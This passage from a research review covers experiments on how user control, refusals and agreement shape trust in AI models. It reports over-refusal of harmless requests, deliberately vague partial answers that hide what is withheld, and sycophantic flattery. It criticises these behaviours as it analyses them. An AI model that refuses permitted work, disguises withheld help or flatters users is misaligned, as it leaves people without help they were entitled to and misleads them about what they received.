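| Each forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
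| 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | – |

Having some control made a large difference, but cutting the permitted adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 had no detectable effect on people's choices.

Adjusting forecasts by two percentiles also earned participants almost nothing. The second study paid 50 cents for an average error of up to five percentiles, and 10 cents less for each further five. At the model's average error of 17.5, the bonus was 20 cents. Someone who moved every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would have cut the error to 15.5 at best, which still paid 20 cents. The jump from 47 to 68 per cent is therefore hard to explain by what people could gain from adjusting. Participants with a limit of two percentiles didn't even use all of it, moving the forecasts by 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome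 rather than greater control, though they add that limits below 2 or above 10 percentiles might have changed the result.

More control led to better forecasts, but mainly because more people used the model. In the third study, nobody could ignore the model for the first ten forecasts. During those forecasts, people who had to accept the model's output unchanged made significantly smaller errors than people who could adjust it freely. People's adjustments mostly made this model's forecasts worse, so a tight limit on them was useful. When people later chose their own method, those who chose to adjust by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, those who adjusted freely by 20.3, and those who did not use the model by 24.5.

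These results are about use, and the evidence on trust is less clear. In the first two studies, participants rated their confidence in the model after they finished forecasting. Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences in these ratings between the groups, although some groups in the first study had been more than twice as likely as another to choose the model. This fits the idea that control replaces trust, with people accepting a model because using it seems less risky, even though they don't trust it more.

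The third study gives some support to the opposite idea, that control produces trust. After the first ten forecasts, its 818 participants learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 per cent now chose to follow it without adjustments, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been forced to follow it. Those who had been able to adjust the model also had more confidence in it relative to their confidence in themselves. If control merely replaced trust, these participants should have been reluctant to give it up.

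I wouldn't put much weight on this difference alone.

Between 51 and 53 per cent of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to keep adjusting it. The people who had followed it unchanged had made no forecasts of their own, so they had no feedback on how hard the task was, and some may have wanted to try forecasting themselves.

Control also makes people more willing to rely on human forecasts. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered people the forecasts of either the model or an earlier participant. Being able to adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose the human from 21 to 41 per cent. People apparently dislike committing to any imperfect adviser whose advice they can't adjust.

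At least one close replication has found the same main result. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day, with help from a model that was off by 80 bikes on average. When people could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9 per cent chose to use it, compared with 51.1 per cent when they could change nothing. About half of the participants also saw graphs of how the model used each input. The graphs had no significant effect on whether people chose to use the model (63.9 against 60.2 per cent), so in this task people cared more about being able to change the predictions than about understanding them.

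Adjustments sometimes helped. Sixty-eight people made smaller errors than the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Wanting to adjust an imperfect model can therefore be reasonable, particularly for people who have information the model lacks.

### Inputs, method and the final answer

A user can control an AI system at different points. The tenant with the broken boiler could decide which facts to give the assistant, choose which model writes the letter, or edit the letter afterwards. The experiments on adjustable forecasts only cover control over the final answer, like editing the letter.

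Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated an experiment in which people could adjust the final answer, and added conditions in which people chose the algorithm or changed its training inputs. Choosing the algorithm reduced aversion, but changing the inputs did not. Control over both the process and the final answer worked no better than control over only one. The replication only partly confirmed the earlier findings, so the effect of adjustable answers may be less dependable than the figures from Dietvorst and colleagues suggest.

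One possible reason inputs matter less is that people can't easily tell what a changed input did to the result, but can see what they have done when they edit an answer or pick an algorithm. Choosing the method can also give users effective control. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, people don't always pick the best forecasting model but are often good at avoiding the worst ones, and letting them choose can make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust the forecasts later.

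Westphal, Vössing and colleagues (2023), in *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration*, provide more direct evidence on trust. In three experiments, they let some users adjust an AI system's recommendations. These users reported trusting and understanding the system more, and they took more of its advice. Explanations had mixed effects, because they helped people follow the system's reasoning but also made the task more complex. These results suggest that adjustability affects trust as well as use, but they don't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

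Control by somebody else may work about as well. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, asked 181 people to play a team leader who was filling a vacancy. They rated three applicants, saw what they believed was an AI system's recommendation for each, and then rated the applicant again. The researchers compared four versions and measured weight of advice, the share of the distance to the recommendation that people moved:

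| What participants had or heard | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| The recommendation alone | 0.06 |
| Settings for the system's priorities | 0.30 |
| A colleague had used the AI to produce the recommendation | 0.25 |
| An experienced colleague had verified the recommendations | 0.33 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only verification by a colleague differed significantly from the recommendation alone. But the settings group scored almost as high, and a direct test found practically no difference between it and the two groups with a colleague, so the result doesn't show that verification works and settings don't. Oddly, the degrees of freedom for the main test imply 187 participants rather than 181.

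Even people who saw only the recommendation could ignore it, so they already had full control over the final answer. Zysk and colleagues note that Westphal and colleagues treated a similar arrangement as high control. This may be why extra settings added less than expected. The verification result suggests that people may also value control partly because it reassures them that someone will catch mistakes, and may not much mind who does.

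### Control that changes nothing

In the hiring experiment, participants could adjust the system's settings, for example by telling it to give more weight to communication skills. The settings did not affect the recommendations, which the researchers had written in advance. If the settings did lead participants to use the advice more, it wasn't because participants had more influence over it.

In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer called this kind of mismatch the *illusion of control*. People who choose their own lottery ticket, for instance, may feel more likely to win, although every ticket has the same chance. CNN's *Illusion of control* applies the idea to "placebo buttons", which do nothing when pressed, such as some at pedestrian crossings and in lifts. Langer told CNN that such buttons "do have a psychological effect".

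The illusion of control may be much less common than psychologists thought. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted, unless it really did make that outcome more likely. So people in the forecasting experiments who could move a forecast by two percentiles may not have believed that this would earn them more money. They may have wanted a say for its own sake.

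Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, gave people settings for deciding which posts a social media feed would show first. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), including Vaccaro, studied this placebo effect again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* and found it "much smaller in magnitude than originally reported". Adding settings that do nothing may therefore do little to make an AI assistant more popular.

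Vaccaro and colleagues also found that when a feed didn't show what people expected, they often held themselves responsible, even if the settings were not real. This finding may matter more for trust. If an assistant has many settings, users could think they have configured it badly and blame themselves for its mistakes, so their trust in it would fall less than it should.

Feeling in control can also lead people to take greater risks, even when the control is real. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) studied this with personal information in *Misplaced Confidences*. In their experiments, students had more or less control over whether their survey answers would be published, but not over who could then see and use them. Students with more control over publication were more willing to disclose sensitive information. In this *privacy control paradox*, a control meant to protect people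 can leave them more exposed if they respond by revealing more than it protects.

A privacy setting that lets users delete old conversations could make them comfortable enough to describe a medical problem to an assistant. The setting gives them real control over what stays in the history, but it has little bearing on what the company does with the description before they delete it.

### When correcting a system lowers trust

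Some studies find no clear effect of control on trust, or find that trust falls. In *Trust and Perceived Control in Burnout Support Chatbots* (Degachi, Al Owayyed and Tielman, 2023), students and recent graduates talked to a chatbot that proposed three goals for coping with burnout. Everyone could accept or reject a goal, and one group could also correct it.

Being able to correct goals did not clearly make people feel more in control. With only 12 and 11 usable responses in the two groups, the data were about as likely if correction made no difference as if it did. The chatbot often misunderstood people, and Degachi and colleagues suspect that these misunderstandings affected people's sense of control more than the ability to correct goals did. The experiment therefore can't show how correction affects trust.

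Across both groups, people who felt more in control rated the chatbot as more benevolent (a correlation of 0.45). Only 35 people completed the study, though the researchers estimate that they needed at least 154, and the correlations with competence (0.29) and general trust (0.22) were too weak to establish in a sample that small. If the pattern is real, users may mistake control for a sign of goodwill, and this could lead them to trust the chatbot more. The effect may also run the other way, with people feeling more in control because they already saw the chatbot as kind.

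Many participants believed that they had influenced the chatbot. Of the 25 who said whether its suggestions had improved during the conversation, 13 thought they had. But the chatbot always suggested an irrelevant goal, then the most relevant one, then another irrelevant one, and it determined relevance from a questionnaire rather than from the conversation.

Degachi and colleagues also summarise earlier studies with conflicting results. Two found that people trusted a system more when they could give it feedback, and in one of these, people seemed to trust it too much. But in a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, people who corrected a simulated face detector trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved after their corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a mistake may make people more likely to remember it.

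This doesn't necessarily contradict the forecasting experiments. Participants there could adjust the model, but they never had to find its mistakes and saw no correct answers while they worked. Being allowed to change an answer may make people more willing to accept a system, while having to correct it reminds them how often it is wrong. A tenant who is allowed to edit an assistant's letter to the landlord could well trust the assistant more than a tenant who has to fix the address, the date and the amount of rent, and the second tenant's loss of trust would be reasonable.

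### What changes with language models

Many of these results come from systems unlike today's assistants. Bohlen and colleagues used a statistical model, Zysk and colleagues used scripted recommendations, and the burnout chatbot learned from sample conversations that one of the researchers wrote. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of perceived control with an agent built on the large language model GPT-4o-mini.

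The agent wrote messages for 450 people in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Beforehand, participants supplied real information about themselves, including facts that they didn't want the others in the chat to know. Zhang and colleagues varied how much of this information the agent could use: all of it, only the part that was not sensitive, or none. They also varied how independently it acted:

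- With no autonomy, it asked for approval before sending each message, and the user could edit the message first.
- With risk-contingent autonomy, it sent messages by itself but asked for approval when another model detected sensitive information.
- With full autonomy, it sent everything by itself while the user watched.

Participants trusted the agent that asked only about risky messages more than the agent that always asked (β = 0.49), and they were less concerned about privacy (β = −0.79). Full autonomy had no significant effect on either measure. These coefficients seem to describe agents that could use all of the participant's information, since the analysis let the effect of autonomy vary with the amount of information. Asking only about risky messages helped less when the agent had less to reveal. Denying the agent any personal information raised trust about twice as much as asking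 only about risky messages did (β = 0.97).

More control did not simply mean more trust, since trust in the agent that always asked was not detectably different from trust in the fully autonomous one. People also felt 0.48 points more in control of the agent that asked only about risky messages than of the one that always asked, although they could veto fewer of its messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people and push responsibility onto them. That would also be a concern for coding agents that ask permission for each command.

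Zhang and colleagues then tested whether perceived control explained the gain in trust. The estimated indirect effect through perceived control was 0.20 points, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.39. The estimate for perceived usefulness was also 0.20, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42. Only the first result is statistically significant, and only just, but the two are almost identical, so the paper's conclusion that the agent affected trust exclusively through perceived control is too strong. As in other mediation analyses, something else could also have raised both perceived control and trust.

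One possible explanation for users' trust is the agent's behaviour. An agent that stops just before revealing a secret shows that it can recognise what its user cares about, which is evidence of competence, and perhaps of alignment, whether or not the user feels in control. This explanation also fits the finding that participants who experienced a missed warning reported less trust than those who did not.

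The experiment tests the link between perceived control and trust using a language model, but it does not retest the result on small adjustments. Participants did not choose between using the agent and writing the messages themselves, and those who could edit a message could edit all of it. The forecasting design is also hard to apply to an assistant that only writes drafts, because its users can always change the text, like the participants who could use the forecasts freely. An agent that sends the email itself is closer to the forecasting experiment, because its designer has to decide what users may change and when.

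The fall in privacy concern may not have been fully justified. People who approved every message could have stopped any leak, while those who approved only the risky ones depended on a detector that missed about one in six messages containing sensitive information. The second group was still less worried, much as the privacy control paradox would predict. They were also better at recognising whether the agent had leaked something: 68 per cent judged correctly, compared with 62 per cent of those who approved everything. Being able to block every message is of little use to someone who has stopped reading them, but about a third of the people asked only about risky messages still misjudged whether there had been a leak.

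## What refusals do to users' opinion of an assistant

Unlike the models in the forecasting experiments, assistants built on language models can refuse requests, so researchers can compare people's opinions of assistants that comply and assistants that refuse. People clearly dislike refusals. It is much less clear that refusals make them trust an assistant less, because most of this research measures satisfaction or preference rather than trust.

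### How much people dislike refusals

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request, see answers from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to sort the answers by type. Ordinary answers won 36 per cent of the time. Technical refusals, in which the model lacked the information or ability to help, won 16 per cent, and ethical refusals, which cited safety, law or morals, won 8 per cent. Ethical refusals won only 4 per cent of the time against ordinary answers.

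Pasch suggests that people see a technical refusal as just a limitation, while an ethical one can feel like a judgement of their intentions. If so, ethical refusals may provoke psychological reactance. But the data show only which answers people chose, not why, and someone can choose the more useful of two answers without being irritated by the other.

Users penalize an assistant much less for objecting than for refusing. Pasch separately counted ethical disclaimers, in which the model raises a concern but still attempts the task, much like the assistant that warned the tenant about eviction. Responses with these disclaimers won 27 per cent of comparisons with ordinary answers. After controlling for model and answer length, a disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by about 7 percentage points and an ethical refusal by about 37. The tenant's assistant also waited for confirmation, which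 Arena's users never had to give, so users might have judged it more harshly.

The wording of a refusal also affects how people judge it. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about technical limits and one about policy restrictions. People found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else. Pasch likewise found that longer refusals on ethical grounds did better, though length is only a rough sign of a good explanation.

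Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran an experiment that also varied why people were asking. They had 480 people in the United States put eight questions each to chatbots and rate every answer immediately, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Each question came with a motive to act out. For "How do vaccines work?", the participant was either a medical student with an assignment or someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. GPT-4o had written five answers to each question in advance:

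- Full compliance answers the question completely.
- Partial compliance gives general information and leaves out the specifics, without mentioning that anything is missing.
- Redirection declines and offers information on a related topic.
- An explained refusal declines and gives a reason.
- A direct refusal only declines.

Every participant saw full compliance four times and each of the other answers once. For half of the participants, the full answers went with the benign motives and the refusals with the malicious ones. For the other half it was the reverse. The first column of figures below gives the average ratings of full compliance on seven-point scales, and the other columns give the difference from it:

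| Rating | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Redirection | Explained refusal | Direct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.38 | −1.42 | −2.79 | −3.08 | −3.68 |
| Appropriateness | 5.96 | −0.62 | −1.71 | −1.45 | −2.36 |
| Satisfaction | 5.52 | −1.41 | −2.74 | −2.68 | −3.45 |
| Willingness | 5.49 | −1.21 | −2.25 | −2.19 | −2.98 |
| Transparency | 5.35 | −0.94 | −1.77 | −1.10 | −2.63 |
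| Frustration | 2.30 | +1.11 | +2.27 | +2.31 | +2.85 |
| Disturbance | 1.88 | +0.26 | +1.10 | +1.20 | +1.58 |

Satisfaction with a direct refusal was therefore about 2.07 out of 7 (5.52 − 3.45). Giving a reason improved users' ratings, especially for transparency. Redirection, which Zheng and colleagues adapted from Wester and colleagues, was not clearly better than an explained refusal, so the earlier preference for redirection may depend on what the assistant offers instead.

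None of the ten survey questions was about trust. The closest was about "willingness", meaning how likely people would be to continue using the chatbot. But people may intend to use an assistant they don't trust, like the students who called AI terrible at maths and used it anyway. The survey also didn't measure whether people felt in control. Its results show that compliance pleases people, but not whether it does so by making them feel in control.

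### Motives and expectations

People preferred full compliance whether their assigned motive was benign or malicious. Participants acting out a malicious motive even rated compliance more ethically appropriate than any of the refusals. Zheng and colleagues call the preference concerning, but the experiment is a mild test of it because they worded the questions neutrally and screened all the answers for harmful content. A correct explanation of how vaccines work is little help to someone who wants to lie about them, so answering was arguably right. Participants might have judged compliance differently if the chatbot had written the false speech. The researchers also couldn't confirm that people stayed in their roles.

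The best predictor of people's reactions was how well the answer matched their expectations about what information the chatbot should share. Its effect size was 0.73 for satisfaction and 0.61 for willingness to continue, but only 0.39 for frustration and 0.09 for feeling disturbed. Motive had an effect of zero, to three decimal places, on both satisfaction and willingness to continue. (Each effect size has a maximum of 1, but they are not shares of a single total, since those for satisfaction add up to more than 1.) The two larger effects are less informative than they look, because someone who is pleased with an answer will probably also report that it was what they expected.

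Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with benign ones. Their figures point the other way. Their statistical model includes a term for whether the answer suited the motive, but in this design the motive and the type of answer already determine that. The separate coefficients therefore have no unique values, and one can only interpret the total for each combination. For satisfaction, compared with a full answer to someone with a benign motive, the totals are:

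direct refusal, malicious motive: −3.14 + 0.47 − 0.61 = −3.28

direct refusal, benign motive: −3.14 − 0.80 = −3.94

Motive had some effect on satisfaction. People were understandably less satisfied with a direct refusal when they had a good reason for asking. The same was true of explained refusals and redirection, but motive made little difference for partial compliance (−1.58 and −1.56).

### Is the goodwill from partial compliance deserved?

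Partial compliance was easily the most popular alternative to a full answer. Compared with a direct refusal, it cut the loss of satisfaction by 59 per cent and the added frustration by 61 per cent. Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a way to keep people safe without annoying them, particularly when an assistant can't tell why someone is asking.

But they define it as an answer that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". They instructed GPT-4o not to say that the answer had limits, and they describe the result as an illusion of compliance. The user may not notice that part of the request was refused.

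Participants partly noticed that information was being withheld, since they rated partial compliance 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer. But they also rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reason (−0.94 against −1.10). The question was whether the chatbot seemed transparent in deciding what to disclose, and partial compliance hid that decision.

Some of the goodwill is probably deserved. General information can be useful, and Zheng and colleagues point out that people also use such tactics with each other to be polite. But the experiment can't show how much of the goodwill came from gratitude for the information and how much from not knowing what was missing. That would take a sixth answer, with the same general information and a sentence saying that it leaves out the details. Redirection comes closest and scored much worse, but its information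 was also further from what people had asked for.

Suppose a tenant asks how to withhold rent legally, and the assistant replies that the rules vary and good communication with the landlord is important. The tenant could easily conclude that there is nothing more definite to know, whereas after an open refusal they would at least know to ask a housing charity. The vague answer leaves them feeling better served and more in control when they are actually less able to get the information elsewhere, so the assistant does not deserve any goodwill that depends on this mistake.

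An assistant that helps with only part of a task can say so. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude may decline part of a task and need not always give its reasons, but should not hand over a deliberately worse answer as if it were its best.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe-completions. Earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The new method scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. A dangerous answer therefore scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low even if it is perfectly safe. Helpfulness includes giving clear reasons for refusing and useful alternatives, so the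 model can still score well when it can't do what the user asked.

In one test, Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the currents and resistances needed to ignite a pyrotechnic mixture from 25 metres away. It openly declined to give the figures, explained that they could enable harm, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers instead. In OpenAI's tests, which used automatic graders and human reviewers, models trained to respond this way were more helpful than models trained to refuse, and safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. Yuan and colleagues did not compare open with disguised partial help or measure users' trust, so their results don't show how much popularity an assistant loses by being open about what it withholds.

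Zheng and colleagues also tested whether training encourages partial compliance. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a program that scores possible answers. The researchers used five reward models and GPT-4o to score all five types of answer. Partial compliance often scored lowest. Several of these six models ranked direct refusal first when the user's motive was malicious, though two ranked full compliance first for openly harmful requests regardless of motive. Nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal.

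Zheng and colleagues see this as a failure to reflect what users want, but a low score for a deliberately vague answer may be a good thing. If developers trained assistants to match these users' preferences more closely, the assistants could learn to hide their refusals.

### False answers and missing answers

An assistant that doesn't know the answer can refuse or guess. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people react to each. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions, one at a time, with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Some answers were true and some were deliberately false, and nobody told participants which were which. There were five groups:

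| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Few refusals, with or without explanations (two groups) | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Many refusals, with or without explanations (two groups) | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Refusals were worded as "I'm unable to answer that question" or something close to it. The explained versions added that the AI had either not found enough relevant information or found conflicting information.

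In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then refusals. True answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones on a five-point scale, and answers of either kind averaged about 1.9 points higher than refusals. Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, so they had some idea which answers were wrong.

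People were choosing a plausible answer that might be right over no answer, which does not mean they would rather be misled than refused. The average accuracy rating was 3.50 out of 5, so false answers must have scored about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. Mistakes also had no consequences for these people. A tenant who could lose their home by following bad advice would have more reason to prefer a refusal, but they too may not realise that the advice is bad.

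Explanations helped only when refusals were rare. When the assistant refused two of the 18 questions, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues infer that explanations can't make up for refusing too often. Another possible cause is repetition. Participants who saw four refusals read each of the two explanations twice, and the second time it may have looked like a stock phrase.

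Even rare, explained refusals lowered average satisfaction, which was 3.21 across all 18 questions in the group that received them and 3.38 in the group without refusals. Two unsatisfying responses out of 18 would make almost exactly this difference, so the refusals don't seem to have lowered people's opinion of the other answers.

Participants rated the system's answers as equally accurate and equally confident whether or not it also refused some questions. They could reasonably have inferred that an assistant that sometimes admits it can't answer is more reliable when it does, but they didn't. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that users don't automatically recognise caution as good judgement.

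But refusing did not make these systems' remaining answers more accurate. Half of the answers were false in every group, because the researchers removed equal numbers of true and false answers to make room for refusals. Participants who gave the refusing systems no extra credit were therefore right. A fairer test would have the system refuse only questions it would otherwise get wrong. If it refused four of the nine questions it would get wrong, 9 of its remaining 14 answers, or 64 per cent, would be true. People could then notice the higher accuracy, though they might need feedback on which answers were correct.

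### Do refusals reduce trust?

Nahar and colleagues come closer to measuring trust than Zheng and colleagues or Pasch, because they had participants rate the whole system at the end on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy, believable and reliable. The average score did not differ significantly between the five groups, so people who had just seen four refusals rated the system about as highly as people who had seen none. They cite an earlier study in which systems that withheld uncertain predictions seemed just as competent and trustworthy as systems that always gave one.

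This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which each refusal reduces trust. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers analysed only the average of the 13 items, which also covered whether the AI was friendly, pleasant and useful. The refusals were also admissions of ignorance, not objections to what the user wanted. Pasch's results suggest that people mind this kind less than ethical refusals, which might do more damage.

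Participants who strongly preferred definite answers and disliked ambiguity rated the systems that refused lower than the one that never did. They had completed a short questionnaire on this trait, called *need for cognitive closure*, before the questions began, with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". Among people one standard deviation above the average, the system that never refused scored 0.41 points higher overall. There was no significant difference at average and low levels.

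People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. An assistant that always answered would please them most, and they would be the least likely to notice its mistakes. They did not dislike individual refusals any more than other people did, but they seem to have held the refusals against the system as a whole.

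All of these comparisons cover single questions or short series of unrelated ones. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for weeks may take a refusal more personally than a paid participant who has just asked about vaccines. Tang and colleagues' study of mental health support, *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), treats refusals as experiences that develop over an interaction.

### When users are right to be annoyed

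Many refusals are *over-refusals*, in which a model declines a request it could safely and correctly have fulfilled. In Pasch's data, 70 per cent of ethical refusals were responses to requests that OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged as unsafe, such as light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games. The tool can miss a dangerous request in mild language, so not all of these refusals were errors. Even so, people penalised refusals more when there was less reason for them. Refusals of unflagged requests won 7 per cent of comparisons, compared with 11 per cent for flagged requests and 15 per cent for requests flagged as illicit.

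Over-refusal can also disrupt serious work. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested models on translating and summarising material for criminal courts, where the work involves descriptions of violence. The models refused on content or ethical grounds in 6.4 per cent of translations and 7.2 per cent of summaries. A court clerk would have good reason to distrust such a model's ability to get through a case file.

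Users sometimes have a better moral case for a request than the assistant has for refusing it. Pattison and colleagues (*Blind Refusal*, 2026) built 1,290 cases around people who want to get round a rule, and found that models refuse to help even when the rule is unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Suppose a landlord invented a rule against complaining to the council, and a tenant asked an assistant for help getting round it. An assistant that refused would be siding with the landlord, and the tenant would have good reason to doubt its alignment as well as its competence.

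Refusing whenever in doubt is also a poor way to avoid errors. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, gave the fewest false answers to the questions it attempted, but refused 57 per cent of the questions it could have answered. Askell and Carlsmith reject "refuse-if-in-doubt" help and want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

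Users can also learn more from a needless refusal than from a routine success. Suppose a well-built assistant refuses 1 in 100 harmless requests and a badly built one refuses 10 in 100. One refusal of a harmless request then multiplies the odds that the assistant is badly built by 10, while one fulfilled request multiplies them by 90/99, or about 0.91. These figures are invented, but users are right to react far more strongly to a refusal than to a success whenever good assistants rarely refuse harmless requests and bad ones do so much more often. A good assistant should refuse harmful requests more often than a bad one, so refusing a harmful request should raise the user's trust. But users who are sure that their request is harmless will trust the assistant less after a refusal, even when they are wrong about the request.

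## What agreement and disagreement do to trust

An assistant can do everything its users ask and still contradict them, for example by writing a tenant's letter but disputing the tenant's view of the law. If people then trust the assistant less, the reason can't be that it failed to help, though that probably explains much of people's dislike of refusals. Experiments on agreement also measure trust more often than experiments on refusals do.

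### Disagreement as a threat to freedom

Psychologists have a ready explanation for why contradiction might cost trust. According to the theory of psychological reactance, which Jack Brehm published in 1966, people who sense a threat to their freedom try to restore it. The freedom can be as modest as holding one's own opinion. Someone who feels pushed gets irritated and starts looking for faults in what the other party says. Applied to an assistant, the theory predicts this path:

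disagreement → threat to freedom → irritation and fault-finding → lower trust

An assistant that agrees poses no such threat, so its users should trust it more.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested this path with 224 people in the United States. Each participant chatted for about six minutes with an agent built on GPT-4o. The topic was self-driving cars, on which people in a pretest were almost evenly split. Every agent was supposed to open with a balanced overview and ask for the participant's opinion. What it did next depended on random assignment:

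- Adaptive agents sided with the participant, stressing only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics.
- Consistent agents kept presenting both sides.

Half of the agents of each kind also praised the participant with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other half kept a neutral, professional tone.

Reactance averaged 2.09 with the adaptive agents and 2.75 with the consistent ones. The difference is statistically significant but small, with stance accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.04). Both averages are low if, as seems likely, they are on a scale from 1 to 7. Sun and Wang write that they added up standardised scores, but those would average about zero, so the published figures must have been calculated another way.

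The consistent agents were a mild threat because they presented the opposing view alongside the participant's own and never argued that the participant was wrong. An agent that argued this might have provoked much more reactance.

Sun and Wang estimate that, by lowering reactance, adaptation raised cognitive trust by 0.25 points (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.42) and the intention to keep using the agent by 0.15 (0.05 to 0.28). They also call the effect on affective trust significant, but the estimate they print is −0.01, with an interval that includes zero (−0.07 to 0.04). These numbers are almost identical to those for a different path a few lines later, so they could be a copying error. As printed, they provide no evidence that reactance affects whether people feel the agent cares about them.

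Even the clearer result has the usual weakness of mediation analysis, because participants weren't randomly assigned to feel reactance. Half of the reactance score comes from statements such as "I found myself looking for flaws in the way information was presented". People also look for flaws in an agent they already distrust, so reactance could lower trust, or distrust could raise the reactance score. The experiment gives some support to the idea that irritation helps explain how agreement affects trust. It can't show that agreement makes people feel in charge, because Sun and Wang didn't ask participants how much control they felt.

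### Praise can give agreement away

Agreement did not always look good. Sun and Wang asked participants whether the agent seemed artificial, insincere or out to please, and reversed the answers to get a score for authenticity:

| | Agent adapted to the participant | Agent presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement therefore seemed more authentic without praise than with it. One participant who got both agreement and praise called the agent "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man. Twenty-six people in that group expressed similar doubts, nearly half the group if the four groups were equal in size. A participant who got agreement in a neutral tone noticed it but attributed it to the quality of their own argument, saying "I think I was making good points".

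The pattern makes sense, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference in each row (0.48 and 0.38) has a standard error of nearly 0.3. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to be significant, and neither difference is that large. Only the contrast between the rows (0.48 + 0.38 = 0.86, with a standard error of about 0.4) is significant, and only barely (p = 0.033). The experiment is therefore some evidence that praise changes how people see agreement, but much weaker evidence that agreement looks insincere with praise or sincere without it.

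Participants also saw little difference between the two tones. When Sun and Wang asked how warm, friendly and complimentary the agent was, the praising agents scored 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81. They report that this difference is significant, which is hard to reconcile with standard errors of 0.11 on each average. A polite chatbot may seem friendly whatever its instructions, or participants in the neutral groups may have taken agreement itself as a compliment. A sharper contrast in tone might have produced a larger effect on authenticity.

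Sun and Wang conclude that agreement with praise lowered trust and agreement without it raised trust, but they don't report average trust for the four groups. Their conclusion depends on another mediation analysis, in which tone changed the indirect effect of agreement on cognitive trust through authenticity by −0.16 points (−0.37 to −0.01). Praise also made the agent feel more like a social presence, and through this was associated with 0.16 points more cognitive trust and 0.27 points more affective trust. A flattering agent may therefore gain trust by seeming warm and lose some by seeming fake, and the net effect on trust could be positive or negative.

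Agreement in a neutral tone may also be the most effective at maintaining people's existing opinions. Of the participants who talked to a neutral, adaptive agent, 72.9 per cent kept or strengthened their initial view, compared with 57.1 per cent of those with a neutral, consistent one. But average opinions didn't change significantly during the experiment, and Sun and Wang also report a slightly larger average change for the consistent agents (0.45 against 0.40).

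### How often assistants side with their users

Sun and Wang told their agents to agree. Ordinary assistants do it without such instructions, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, showed by testing 11 language models on three kinds of text:

- 3,027 were requests for personal advice that people had already answered.
- 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers picked only posts where the community had said yes.
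- 6,560 were statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

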